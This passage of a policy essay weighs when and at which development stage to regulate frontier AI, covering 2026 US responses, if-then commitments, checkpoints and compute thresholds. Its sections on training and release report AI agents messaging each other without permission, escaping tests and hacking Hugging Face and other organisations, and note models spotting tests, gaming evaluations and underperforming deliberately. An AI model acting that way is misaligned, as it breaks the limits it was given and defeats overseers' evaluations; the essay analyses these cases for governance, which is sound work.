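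3. Policymakers would stand by while this happened, probably over 6 to 18 months.

Ball found the leap the most believable of these. Ball thought loss of control was unlikely, because companies that sell access can watch for misuse, and a company would have to be fanatical to publish a model it knew to be catastrophic. Ball considered government indifference the least likely, citing the speed of the pandemic response and the Defense Production Act, under which the federal government could seize a laboratory's computers.

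The argument multiplies probabilities, so its strength depends on how small they are. If each condition has an even chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is one in eight. The government would then respond in time in 87.5 percent of dangerous cases, just short of the 91 percent that justified waiting in the earlier worked example. If the second and third conditions each have a one-in-five chance instead, the figure rises to 98 percent, and waiting is clearly better.

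The conditions are not independent, however, because a sudden leap in capability leaves less time to respond and so makes a failure to respond more likely. The third condition is also too strict, because a government can care a great deal about a danger and still respond too slowly.

### The test in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview put Ball's prediction to the test. Anthropic previewed the model in April 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) describes it as able to find highly complex software flaws and work out how to exploit them. President Trump was due to sign an order on such models on 21 May but cancelled the event because, as PBS's *Trump signs executive order* reported, he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. On 2 June he signed a narrower order that set up a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities.

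Officials then went further than the order. In mid-June, the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to make Anthropic take two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. At the end of the month, the government had OpenAI restrict GPT-5.6 to trusted partners. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the restriction allowed time to test the model's capabilities and that the model launched publicly on 9 July.

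Ball was right that the US government would act and that it could use powers it already had. A binding restriction came less than three months after the first public evidence. But this case was favourable because the developer itself announced the dangerous ability and kept the weights, so the government still had something to restrict.

Events have given less support to the belief that companies would keep closed models under control. 高 reports that shortly before a White House meeting on 4 August, OpenAI and Anthropic each confirmed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Ball had considered misuse by customers, which a company can detect by watching their requests, but this doesn't help when a model breaks out of the developer's own tests.

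Later rules have also not been clearly better. The order does target an ability that a real model had shown, instead of using training compute as a proxy. That also makes it narrow, and its definition would not cover a model that was dangerous only in biology. Five Democratic senators complained that the White House had not explained its criteria or its grounds for restricting Anthropic's models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the review also leaves out open-weight models. Ball trusted companies not to publish the weights of a dangerous model. If a company did publish them, by choice or by mistake, the government would not have reviewed the model beforehand and would have no remedy afterwards.

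### Rules aimed at last year's technology

In *A Moving Target*, Leicht is less confident than Ball that there will be time to react, but doubts that anyone yet knows what to write into a comprehensive law. Leicht published the essay in July 2025, just after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws.

The main example is the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 to regulate AI systems according to their use, such as screening job applicants. When ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, a single model could serve thousands of uses. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models late in the process, including a threshold for training compute. Developers then began to get large gains from inference compute, which the threshold doesn't count. Leicht thinks SB 1047, which also relied on compute thresholds, would have had the same problem if it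 had become law.

Leicht also sees no reliable way to predict the next change. Chip purchases are of little help, because the same chips can train a model or run one. Research papers are a poor guide too, since some ideas take years to matter and others become public only when a company puts them in a product. Effects on jobs and economic growth are easier to measure but may appear too late, because a small improvement can turn a nearly useful system into a very powerful one.

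This last point also counts against waiting. Leicht admits that governments may recognise an important kind of AI only when it is too late, and opposed the moratorium for that reason. Leicht supports measures that suit any kind of AI, such as reporting requirements, outside evaluations and protection for whistleblowers. Barnett, who is much more worried, recommends several of the same measures.

Leicht's criticism of the EU has since proved only partly right. The compute threshold is still in place, but the Commission has adapted the rules through guidelines and a code of practice, without needing a new law.

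### Five years against four months

| | EU AI Act | US response to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Anthropic's preview, April 2026 |
| Legal basis | Act in force, August 2024 | Executive order, 2 June 2026 |
| Ready for use | Powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, 2 August 2026 | Voluntary framework complete, early August 2026 |
| Time from start to finish | About 63 months | About 4 months |
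| Binding on companies | Yes | No |
| Text public | Yes | No |

The European process took about 16 times as long, but it produced a public law backed by fines. The American framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An official had confirmed on 3 August that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The comparison also counts the American process from evidence of danger and the European one from a proposal. Counted from the launch of ChatGPT, the European process took about 44 months.

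Barnett's figures for training efficiency show how much AI can change during these delays. Even at the lowest rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls more than 300-fold in 63 months. Across the full range of rates, it falls by a factor of 1.4 to 3.9 in four months. A legislature that waits for proof and then takes five years to act will be regulating a very different technology. An executive that can act in weeks has a much better case for waiting, but companies may be unable to predict its decisions, and a successor can easily undo them.

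### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Collingridge worried about technologies becoming too established to change, and the evidence dilemma adds the risk that a bad rule will become established too.

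The report's own timing illustrates the difficulty, because its careful summary was missing the most important case soon after publication. The report came out in February 2026 and drew on evidence published before December 2025. On hacking, it cited a competition in which an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and it left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. Two months later Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which the company says has found thousands of vulnerabilities.

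Waiting may not make the evidence clearer. According to the report, models have become better at telling tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so a later test could be less informative than an earlier one.

### Agreeing now on a rule that starts later

A legislature can avoid part of the dilemma by passing a rule now that takes effect only if a stated event occurs. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky describes commitments under which a developer whose model has a certain capability must delay deployment or further development until certain protections are in place. Companies can adopt such commitments voluntarily, and regulators could enforce them.

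In Karnofsky's main example, the trigger is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting that advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

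People who disagree about when the danger will come can accept the same rule, because those who expect it soon also expect the rule to bring protections soon, while those who think it remote expect the rule to require little more than testing. Developers also learn what they have to prepare. By 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published detailed policies along these lines, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most of these frameworks remain voluntary.

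An if-then law removes the delay in writing a rule, but not the delay in noticing that it is needed. Barnett thinks a test that finds a dangerous capability in a finished model comes too late for full containment. Karnofsky would leave a safety margin by applying the protections when tests suggest the capability is near. The developer would probably have to pause development at that point.

Leicht objects that a vague condition, such as the judgement of an expert panel, leaves companies unsure whether they have met it, while a precise test score encourages them to game it by training a model to underperform. The American framework keeps its threshold secret, which makes the test harder to game but prevents companies and the public from judging whether the threshold is sensible.

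Leicht also expects politicians to get little credit for a law that does nothing for years. The June order, which covers only models that pass a capability test, did find political support, but a model with the relevant ability had already appeared by then. That support is therefore not evidence that politicians would back a conditional rule before such a model exists.

### Starting a rule once compliance is cheap

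In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) propose a condition for when a law takes effect, based on the cost of compliance instead of the danger of a model. They say they disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but both expect AI systems to become increasingly able to run safety tests, write reports and monitor for incidents. A law could therefore include an "automatability trigger" that delays it until AI can do most of the compliance work.

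One example is a law that would ban exporting a model's weights without permission if the model cost more than $10 million in compute and makes it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Human experts now do much of the testing for this capability, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. The law would take effect a month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated system could identify such models. To qualify, the system would have to flag no more than 1 percent of safe models by mistake, miss no more than 1 percent of dangerous ones, and cost no more than $10,000 per evaluation. All these figures are illustrative.

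The maximum price is 0.1% of the smallest compute bill the law would cover, so even small developers could pay it. Despite the system's low error rates, about half of its alarms would be false if 10 models in 1,000 were dangerous, because it would catch almost all of those 10 but also flag about 10 safe ones. O'Keefe and Frazier sensibly require the system to produce a summary that people can review.

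Some drawbacks would remain. AI cannot shorten a compulsory six-month wait before release, or replace human testers where the rule requires them. Someone could also misuse the testing system by training a model to maximize its score on making pathogens.

O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge the more serious weakness, which is that dangerous capabilities may arrive before the tools that make compliance cheap, and the law would then start too late. A legislature could guard against this by adding Karnofsky's condition and starting the rule when either condition was met. Companies would usually avoid an expensive rule, but would have to pay for compliance if the danger came first. The government could subsidise testing by human experts at smaller companies until an automated system was ready.

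## Choosing the stage of development

Most existing regulatory duties apply when a developer releases a model to outsiders, because officials can easily observe a release and because the public can then start to misuse the model. Critics think this is too late. Before release, someone may steal the weights, the model may cause an accident during training or testing, or a company may use it to speed up its own AI research. An earlier checkpoint could prevent more of these harms, but the people applying it would know less about the model.

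### Before training

A checkpoint before training could in principle prevent every later harm, because nobody can steal, misuse or lose control of a model that does not exist. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues for this stage on the grounds that some dangerous abilities appear only in real use or after someone modifies the model, and that a sufficiently capable model could recognise a test and hide what it can do. Even if a developer does find a danger, the model is already on its servers, where a thief could copy it or an employee could release it by mistake. The centre wants governments to define which systems are too risky to build, and to demand safety guarantees before development starts.

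Before training begins, officials can examine the planned compute, the training data, the developer's security and its record with earlier models. Filing a plan is a small burden for the developer. If officials reject it, the developer loses the whole project, but it has not yet paid for the computing time.

The centre's first argument also counts against its conclusion. If experts cannot find a danger in a finished model, officials are even less likely to find it in a plan. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 planned models would be dangerous. Officials who caught 60 percent of those by reading plans, and wrongly refused 20 percent of the safe ones, would stop 12 dangerous models and 196 safe ones, or about 16 safe models for each dangerous one. Testers of finished models who caught 90 percent and wrongly refused 5 percent would stop 18 dangerous models and 49 safe ones, or fewer than three safe models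 for each dangerous one. These rates are invented, but an early check would have to be remarkably accurate to avoid stopping many safe models for each dangerous one. Refusal before training is easiest to defend for a narrow class of systems whose worst outcome would be intolerable, such as a model trained specifically to design pathogens.

### During training

A regulator can learn more once training has started, because testers can examine saved versions and monitor how the model behaves. But events in 2026 showed that training itself can be dangerous. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an accident that began while the company was training several research models in May and June. The models worked as agents, using software tools to complete tasks, and OpenAI rewarded them for success. On 12 May, one agent left a message for others, although the agents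 were supposed to work separately. Two weeks later, an agent reached the internet without permission.

An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand its significance. OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed its hacking tests. From 10 July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged the activity on 19 July, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement two days later. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

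A checkpoint at release would never have applied to that model. A checkpoint before internal deployment could have missed it too, because OpenAI was still training and testing it. The best chance of preventing the break-in was during training. When OpenAI later reviewed its records, it found that attempts to get around restrictions, and unauthorised messages between agents, had become more common over a training run that contributed to the model. However, OpenAI had by then used hindsight to improve its monitoring, so the same signs might not have stood out in May.

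Other developers had similar accidents. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models under test had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reported that the company found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. If each incident involved a single run, an inspector reading 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2 percent chance of finding any of them. A regulator would therefore need automated monitoring of every run. On 5 August, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed two more models escaping tests and that the UK's AI Security Institute had revealed further cases.

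Testing saved versions costs the developer little if training continues in the meantime, but a compulsory halt is expensive. If each chip costs $2 per hour, a cluster of 50,000 chips costs $2.4 million for each idle day. OpenAI accepted this kind of expense after the incident, when it delayed its frontier training runs and locked away the research model's weights.

Checkpoints at this stage can also cause the accidents they are meant to prevent. OpenAI ran its hacking tests to learn what its models could do, with weaker safeguards than it used on its public products. The agents rarely gave up, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed with one another during the incident came from a group that no OpenAI model had ever solved. A regulator that asks for more such tests should also set standards for isolating them and for stopping agents that make no progress.

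### Before internal deployment

A checkpoint just before staff begin using a model can prevent harm from its use inside the company. The model's weights are already worth stealing by then, and the checkpoint can only require better security against theft. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that companies often give researchers versions that comply with any request. Staff may also let a model change the company's code or start training runs, which are permissions no customer could give it. Testers at this stage can examine something close to the finished model and check which permissions it will have.

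Any delay reduces the developer's productivity. Kwon and Casper cite a 2025 statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90 percent of the company's code. They also cite OpenAI's goals of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. People who want a checkpoint at this stage worry about this same use, because if models design and train their successors, capabilities could grow too fast for people to understand or control the result, and the growth could happen entirely inside one company.

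The gap between internal and public models has been fairly short. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones on average in early 2026. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. But a company could keep a model to itself indefinitely, as OpenAI meant to do with the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in shows that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A strict checkpoint at release, with nothing before it, would give companies a reason to keep their most capable models where regulators cannot see them.

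The main difficulty with a checkpoint before internal deployment is deciding when it applies. Staff may try a saved version of a model, find it useful and gradually come to depend on it while the company keeps adjusting it. Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on how the model is used, such as whether it has access to sensitive infrastructure, or on how much computing power the company has spent running it. Regulators could verify computing power more easily, but it may be a poor guide to danger. A workable compromise might be to apply the checkpoint when a company first allows a model to change production code or start a training run, since companies already have to grant such permissions deliberately.

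### What the law requires for internal use

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, mention internal use explicitly. Kwon and Casper compared them as they stood in January 2026:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risks from internal use | Confidential summary every quarter | Confidential summary every quarter |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
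| Registration of large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years |
| Protection for employees who report concerns | Yes | No |

Both laws also require large developers to review their risk assessments before they use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word or requires anyone's permission for that use. The quarterly reports are the company's own summaries, and regulators have no independent way to check them. They may also arrive too late. In the OpenAI case, 68 days passed between the first unauthorised message and the security alarm, so the whole episode could have happened between two reports.

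The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would let officials demand a model's code and weights from its developer, but they would first have to know that the model existed. The bill's ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only once the model left the developer's custody.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use. Pistillo argues that it generally does. The Act applies to AI systems that a developer puts into service for its "own use in the Union". It applies to general-purpose models only when a developer places them on the market, but under Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, a developer that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service counts as having placed the model on the market. Almost any model needs to be part of such a system to do useful work inside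 a company. The European Commission's guidelines also give use in internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. Pistillo adds that under the narrower reading, the Act would oddly cover a company's weaker, specialised internal systems but not its most capable ones.

However, a company that keeps a model to itself has not placed it on a market in any ordinary sense. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a separate exemption covers systems built solely for scientific research. Probably the best argument for the narrower reading is in Recital 97, which says the duties should not apply to a developer's own model used in "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this passage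 only in a footnote. A supporter of wider coverage could reply that a model that writes much of the code for the next commercial model is essential to that product.

Both sides rely on the same recital, which EU courts can use to interpret the law's articles but not to override them. The answer matters because signatories to the code of practice must submit detailed reports only on models they place on the market. For a purely internal model, Kwon and Casper expect European regulators to receive mainly a general description of the company's safety procedures, plus reports of serious incidents. Even the wider reading requires some connection with the EU, such as staff there who use the model or its output. A foreign company could perhaps avoid the Act by keeping the model and its output away from its European offices.

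### Before external release

A checkpoint just before release comes too late to prevent accidents in training and most internal misuse, but it can still keep a dangerous model away from the public. Testers can examine the finished product, including its filters and tools, and the developer can still change it without disrupting customers. A delay costs the developer sales, may let a rival release first, and keeps customers from using the model. The developer's staff can keep using it, however, so a long delay may do nothing to slow AI research.

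Release can also happen in steps, although each new user brings some risk. In April 2026, Anthropic investigated a report that an unauthorised group had gained access to Mythos Preview through a supplier's system (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*). This was days after the company had offered the model to a small number of partners. The report concerned access to the model, not theft of its weights, so Anthropic still had control of the model.

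### When approval in advance beats correction afterwards

A regulator has to decide whether the evidence at release is good enough to judge an AI model, or whether to allow the release and correct any mistake later. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) analyzes this choice. Its main example is mergers, such as Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, but the same reasoning applies to other activities with uncertain effects.

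In the model, the regulator first allows or blocks an activity. If it allows the activity, everyone sees the effects during a first period. The regulator can then order the company to undo it, at a cost k, or let it continue for a second period that counts n times as much as the first. The expected value of allowing the activity is

W = E(θ) + n × P(continue) × E(θ if it continues) − k × P(undo)

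where θ is the activity's net benefit to society in the first period, E is an average and P is a probability. Blocking the activity is worth zero, so the regulator should block it when W is negative.

For example, suppose a new AI model has a 60 percent chance of bringing society a benefit of 2 and a 40 percent chance of doing net harm of 4, and n is 3. The average effect in the first period is −0.4. If the model turns out to be good, the second period adds 3 × 2 = 6. If it turns out to be bad, the regulator withdraws it at a cost of k. W is therefore −0.4 + 0.6 × 6 − 0.4k = 3.2 − 0.4k. The regulator should allow the release if k is less than 8, even though the model does slightly more harm than good on average in the first period.

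| Case | Block in advance if undoing costs more than |
|---|---|
| Benefit of 2 or harm of 4, n = 3 | 8 |
| Second period counts for more (n = 5) | 14 |
| Same average but more uncertainty (benefit of 4 or harm of 7) | 17 |
| Much greater harm (benefit of 2 or harm of 20) | 0 (block even if undoing is free) |

More uncertainty strengthens the case for allowing the release, because the regulator can keep a very good AI model and withdraw a very bad one. Bocconi University's summary of the research, *When to Step in*, suggests approval in advance for digital markets because both uncertainty and the cost of undoing mistakes are high. In the research's theoretical model, however, only the high cost supports that advice. The last row of the table is closest to the worry about frontier models, that the first period alone could do more damage than later correction could make up for.

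In the model, the threat of withdrawal can also make companies behave better, but it can discourage a useful project if the company expects to gain less from it than society does. If a company can influence the cost of undoing its decision, it will make that cost higher than is best for society. Ottaviani and Wickelgren point to Facebook's work to integrate WhatsApp into its other services, which would make the services harder to separate. An AI developer could do the same by quickly building a new model into products that hospitals or banks depend on.

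Ottaviani and Wickelgren assume that nobody learns anything about an activity's effects until it begins. Informative tests before release make approval in advance more attractive than it is in their model. If the tests are uninformative, the regulator is close to the situation they model and has to rely mainly on its ability to correct mistakes.

### After release

A regulator has the best evidence at a checkpoint after release, because it can draw on real use by large numbers of people. This is the only stage at which it can directly measure slow effects on education, work or politics. Such a checkpoint costs the developer little unless the regulator orders a change. Withdrawing a model at this stage can be very disruptive for the developer and for customers who have built the model into their own products.

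A checkpoint after deployment fails when the first harm is too large, or when the regulator cannot act on what it learns. While the developer holds the weights, a regulator can order a model taken offline, as the US government did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. Once the weights are public, no company can carry out such an order. The government can prosecute people who misuse the model and ask websites to remove it, but copies will remain on private computers.

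### Why publishing weights removes the later checkpoint

In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's terms, publishing a model's weights makes the cost of undoing a release effectively infinite. In the first case in the table above, if the developer offers the model through its own service and withdrawal costs 1, allowing the release is worth 3.2 − 0.4 = 2.8. If the developer publishes the weights instead, the harm from a bad model continues in both periods, and the value falls to (1 + 3) × −0.4 = −1.6. The regulator should therefore allow the service but not the publication, even though the model and the odds are the same.

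Publication could still be justified if it made the model much more useful, for example because outside researchers could study it freely and users would not depend on one company. Publishing would be better than blocking the model if it raised the benefit of a good model from 2 to more than about 2.67 in each period, without increasing the harm from a bad one. It would be better than the monitored service only if the benefit exceeded about 3.83.

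A checkpoint before a model's weights are published has to cover more than a checkpoint before the model is offered as a monitored service. The Centre for Future Generations cites research in which a small amount of further training, possibly costing as little as $200, removed a model's safeguards. Testers should therefore find out what the model can do without its safeguards and after someone has trained it further for a harmful purpose. They also have to allow for tools that do not exist yet, since nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

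One solution is to make developers wait before they publish a model's weights. In Avin's flow chart, a developer first offers its model through a controlled service for several years while it monitors misuse. An outside auditor then uses that experience to assess the model again. If the model appears safe, the developer or someone else may publish the weights; otherwise a national or international body takes it over. This gives the regulator evidence from real use before publication, which is irreversible, but researchers and small companies would have to wait years for a model that might be out of date by then.

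The table below compares the five stages. "Yes" means that a checkpoint could still prevent the harm if the people applying it recognised the danger.

| Harm | Before training | During training | Before internal deployment | Before external release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | Yes | Partly, by stopping the run or improving security | Partly, by improving security | Partly, but the weights may have been at risk for months | Partly, if the weights are still private |
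| Accidents in training and testing | Yes | Partly, with constant monitoring | Only in later tests | Only in later tests | Only in later tests |
| Unreleased models speeding up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Public misuse of a model whose weights are private | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, once the misuse comes to light |
| Public misuse of a model with open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
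| Slow effects on society | Only by forecast | Only by forecast | Only by forecast | Only by forecast or limited trial | Partly, if the weights are private |

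## Using training compute and company size to decide who is covered

A regulator cannot examine every model, so a checkpoint needs a simple first filter to pick out the few worth examining. Most laws and proposals use training compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) consider it the most suitable measure for this purpose. A developer can estimate it before training and count it easily, and an outsider can check it without seeing the code or data. It also rises with the cost of training, so a high threshold leaves out most small companies and universities.

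Compute is less closely linked to danger. Researchers have found "scaling laws", under which a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as developers use more compute, data and parameters, but particular abilities are harder to predict. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo and colleagues, gives the example of GPT-3. Early versions could barely do arithmetic, but performance jumped at about 2×10^22 FLOP. Regulators can therefore use compute to identify models that are likely to be capable, but not to determine the level of compute at which a particular dangerous ability will appear.

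### Estimating the compute

For a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text, engineers use the approximation

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to correct it.

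Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5×10^13 = 9×10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold of 10^25. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2×10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. With 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6×10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model far above the threshold.

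A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware, and the European Commission's guidelines set out both methods. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9×10^20 in a week. Chips rarely run at full speed, but at 40 percent of full speed, 10,000 A100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 13 weeks. A cloud company that rents out the chips could check the estimate against its own records.

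Outsiders without such records have to estimate training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, has identified 33 public models that it believes reached 10^25 FLOP, but it rates only nine of those estimates as high-precision. When it infers compute from test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimates 1.6×10^25 FLOP for Claude 3 Opus, but the true figure could easily be below the 10^25 threshold.

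### Who the laws cover

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers will often learn this before training ends because they allocate compute in advance, according to *Recital 112*, a part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

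A developer may argue in its notification that its model is an exception. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the extra duties end when the Commission tells the developer that it accepts the argument. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a developer cannot delay them by submitting a weak argument.

The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. This could extend coverage to a model like DeepSeek-V3. However, the panel of 60 experts had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

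California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher than the EU's, at 10^26 operations, and adds a test of company size. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates, have further duties, including the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. The law has no equivalent of the EU's exceptions and designations.

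New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that covered developers who had spent more than $100 million on compute. Later amendments brought it close to California's law, with the same 10^26 threshold and the same revenue test. Revenue is easy to verify, but the test leaves out a lab that has raised billions from investors and does not yet sell anything.

The tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds greatly affects how many models are covered. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, only two have estimates above 10^26, Grok-3 (4.6×10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5×10^26). Eight have no numerical estimate. Developers have released many more models since then. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, and between 10 and 80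 across its scenarios. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecast 103 to 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028.

### How a fixed threshold ages

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, a tenfold fall takes ln 10 / ln r years. That is 2.1 years at the low end of Barnett's range (r = 3) and under seven months at the high end (r = 60). After a tenfold fall, a model that only just exceeds Europe's threshold could be as capable as one that only just exceeds California's today. Pistillo and colleagues cite research in which better methods have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes two and a half years.

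The largest training runs keep growing, and Epoch AI's main projection is that their compute will increase 4.6-fold a year, or about tenfold every 18 months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. It also misses models trained with less compute than the threshold, even when they have abilities that once required a frontier training run.

### Capable models below the threshold

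Capability gains after pre-training weaken the threshold further. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Epoch AI thinks o1-mini was probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, which would put it below even the EU threshold. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in both subjects. DeepSeek built its own reasoning model, R1, on top of V3 and also came close to o1.

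Running a model for longer on a problem improves its results without adding to its training compute, but a regulator may still have some control. Barnett points out that if dangerous results need a lot of inference compute, only large clusters could produce them, and a government might already be monitoring those clusters.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, has a similar effect. Suppose a dense model with 500 billion parameters, trained with 6×10^25 FLOP, generates a trillion tokens of text. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating the text takes 10^24 FLOP. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on that text takes another 1.2×10^23. The EU counts compute used to generate training data, but the total is about a ninth of its threshold. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the version of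 RAISE it first passed, which covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

Fine-tuning can also add a lot of ability for little compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, although fine-tuning typically adds only about 1 percent to the compute used. A model pre-trained with 9×10^24 FLOP would stay below the EU threshold after such fine-tuning, yet it might perform like one trained with between 4.5×10^25 and 1.8×10^26 FLOP. If another company does the fine-tuning, the EU generally treats that company as responsible for a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original compute.

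Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out of the training compute total because it uses little compute, developers repeat it often, and the scaling laws describe pre-training. The first reason has weakened. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported that by mid-2025, industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20 percent of the total. At 20 percent, a model with 9×10^24 FLOP of pre-training would have a total of 1.1×10^25, so counting post-training would put it over the 10^25 FLOP threshold at which EU law presumes systemic risk.

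Lawmakers also face harder choices, such as whether to count the computation lost when a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier saved version. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, they have to decide when training ends. If states answer these questions differently, the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another, and companies would be tempted to count computation in whatever way kept them below the threshold.

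### Compute as a filter only

Heim and Koessler would use compute to trigger notification and testing, then use capability tests rather than compute to decide which safeguards a model needs. Safeguards could apply as a precaution in the meantime, provided the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary. Pistillo and colleagues also see compute as a filter and want a built-in way to update the threshold. They add that courts could use the threshold without any new law, for example as evidence that a developer should have foreseen a harm.

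Using the threshold as a first filter before testing answers the complaint that many models above it are harmless, because notification takes little effort and those models will pass the tests. It does not help with dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody is required to test them. If 20 models in 1,000 are dangerous and the filter catches 15 of them, even perfect tests afterwards will miss the other five. The threshold should therefore be set on the low side, as long as the duties it triggers stay light.

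Cohere, which develops language models, argues in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that training compute is the wrong measure for deciding who is covered. It says that data quality, model design and later optimisation all affect capability, and that risk also depends on how people use a model. Its example is Falcon 180B, which performs worse than Llama-3 8B despite having about 22 times as many parameters.

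That example is weaker evidence than it seems because it compares the models' size, not their training compute. Meta trained the smaller model on far more text, so by the 6ND formula, Falcon's training took only about five times as much compute. Llama-3 was also newer, so part of its advantage reflects better methods. Regulators could account for better methods by updating the threshold.

Comparisons between models of the same period give Cohere better support. xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Cohere's advice is still close to Heim and Koessler's. It recommends thresholds that change over time, clearer rules for counting compute, and other measures alongside or instead of it. Heim and Koessler agree that capability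 tests track risk better than compute does, but point out that nobody can run those tests before a model exists.

### Covering companies instead of models

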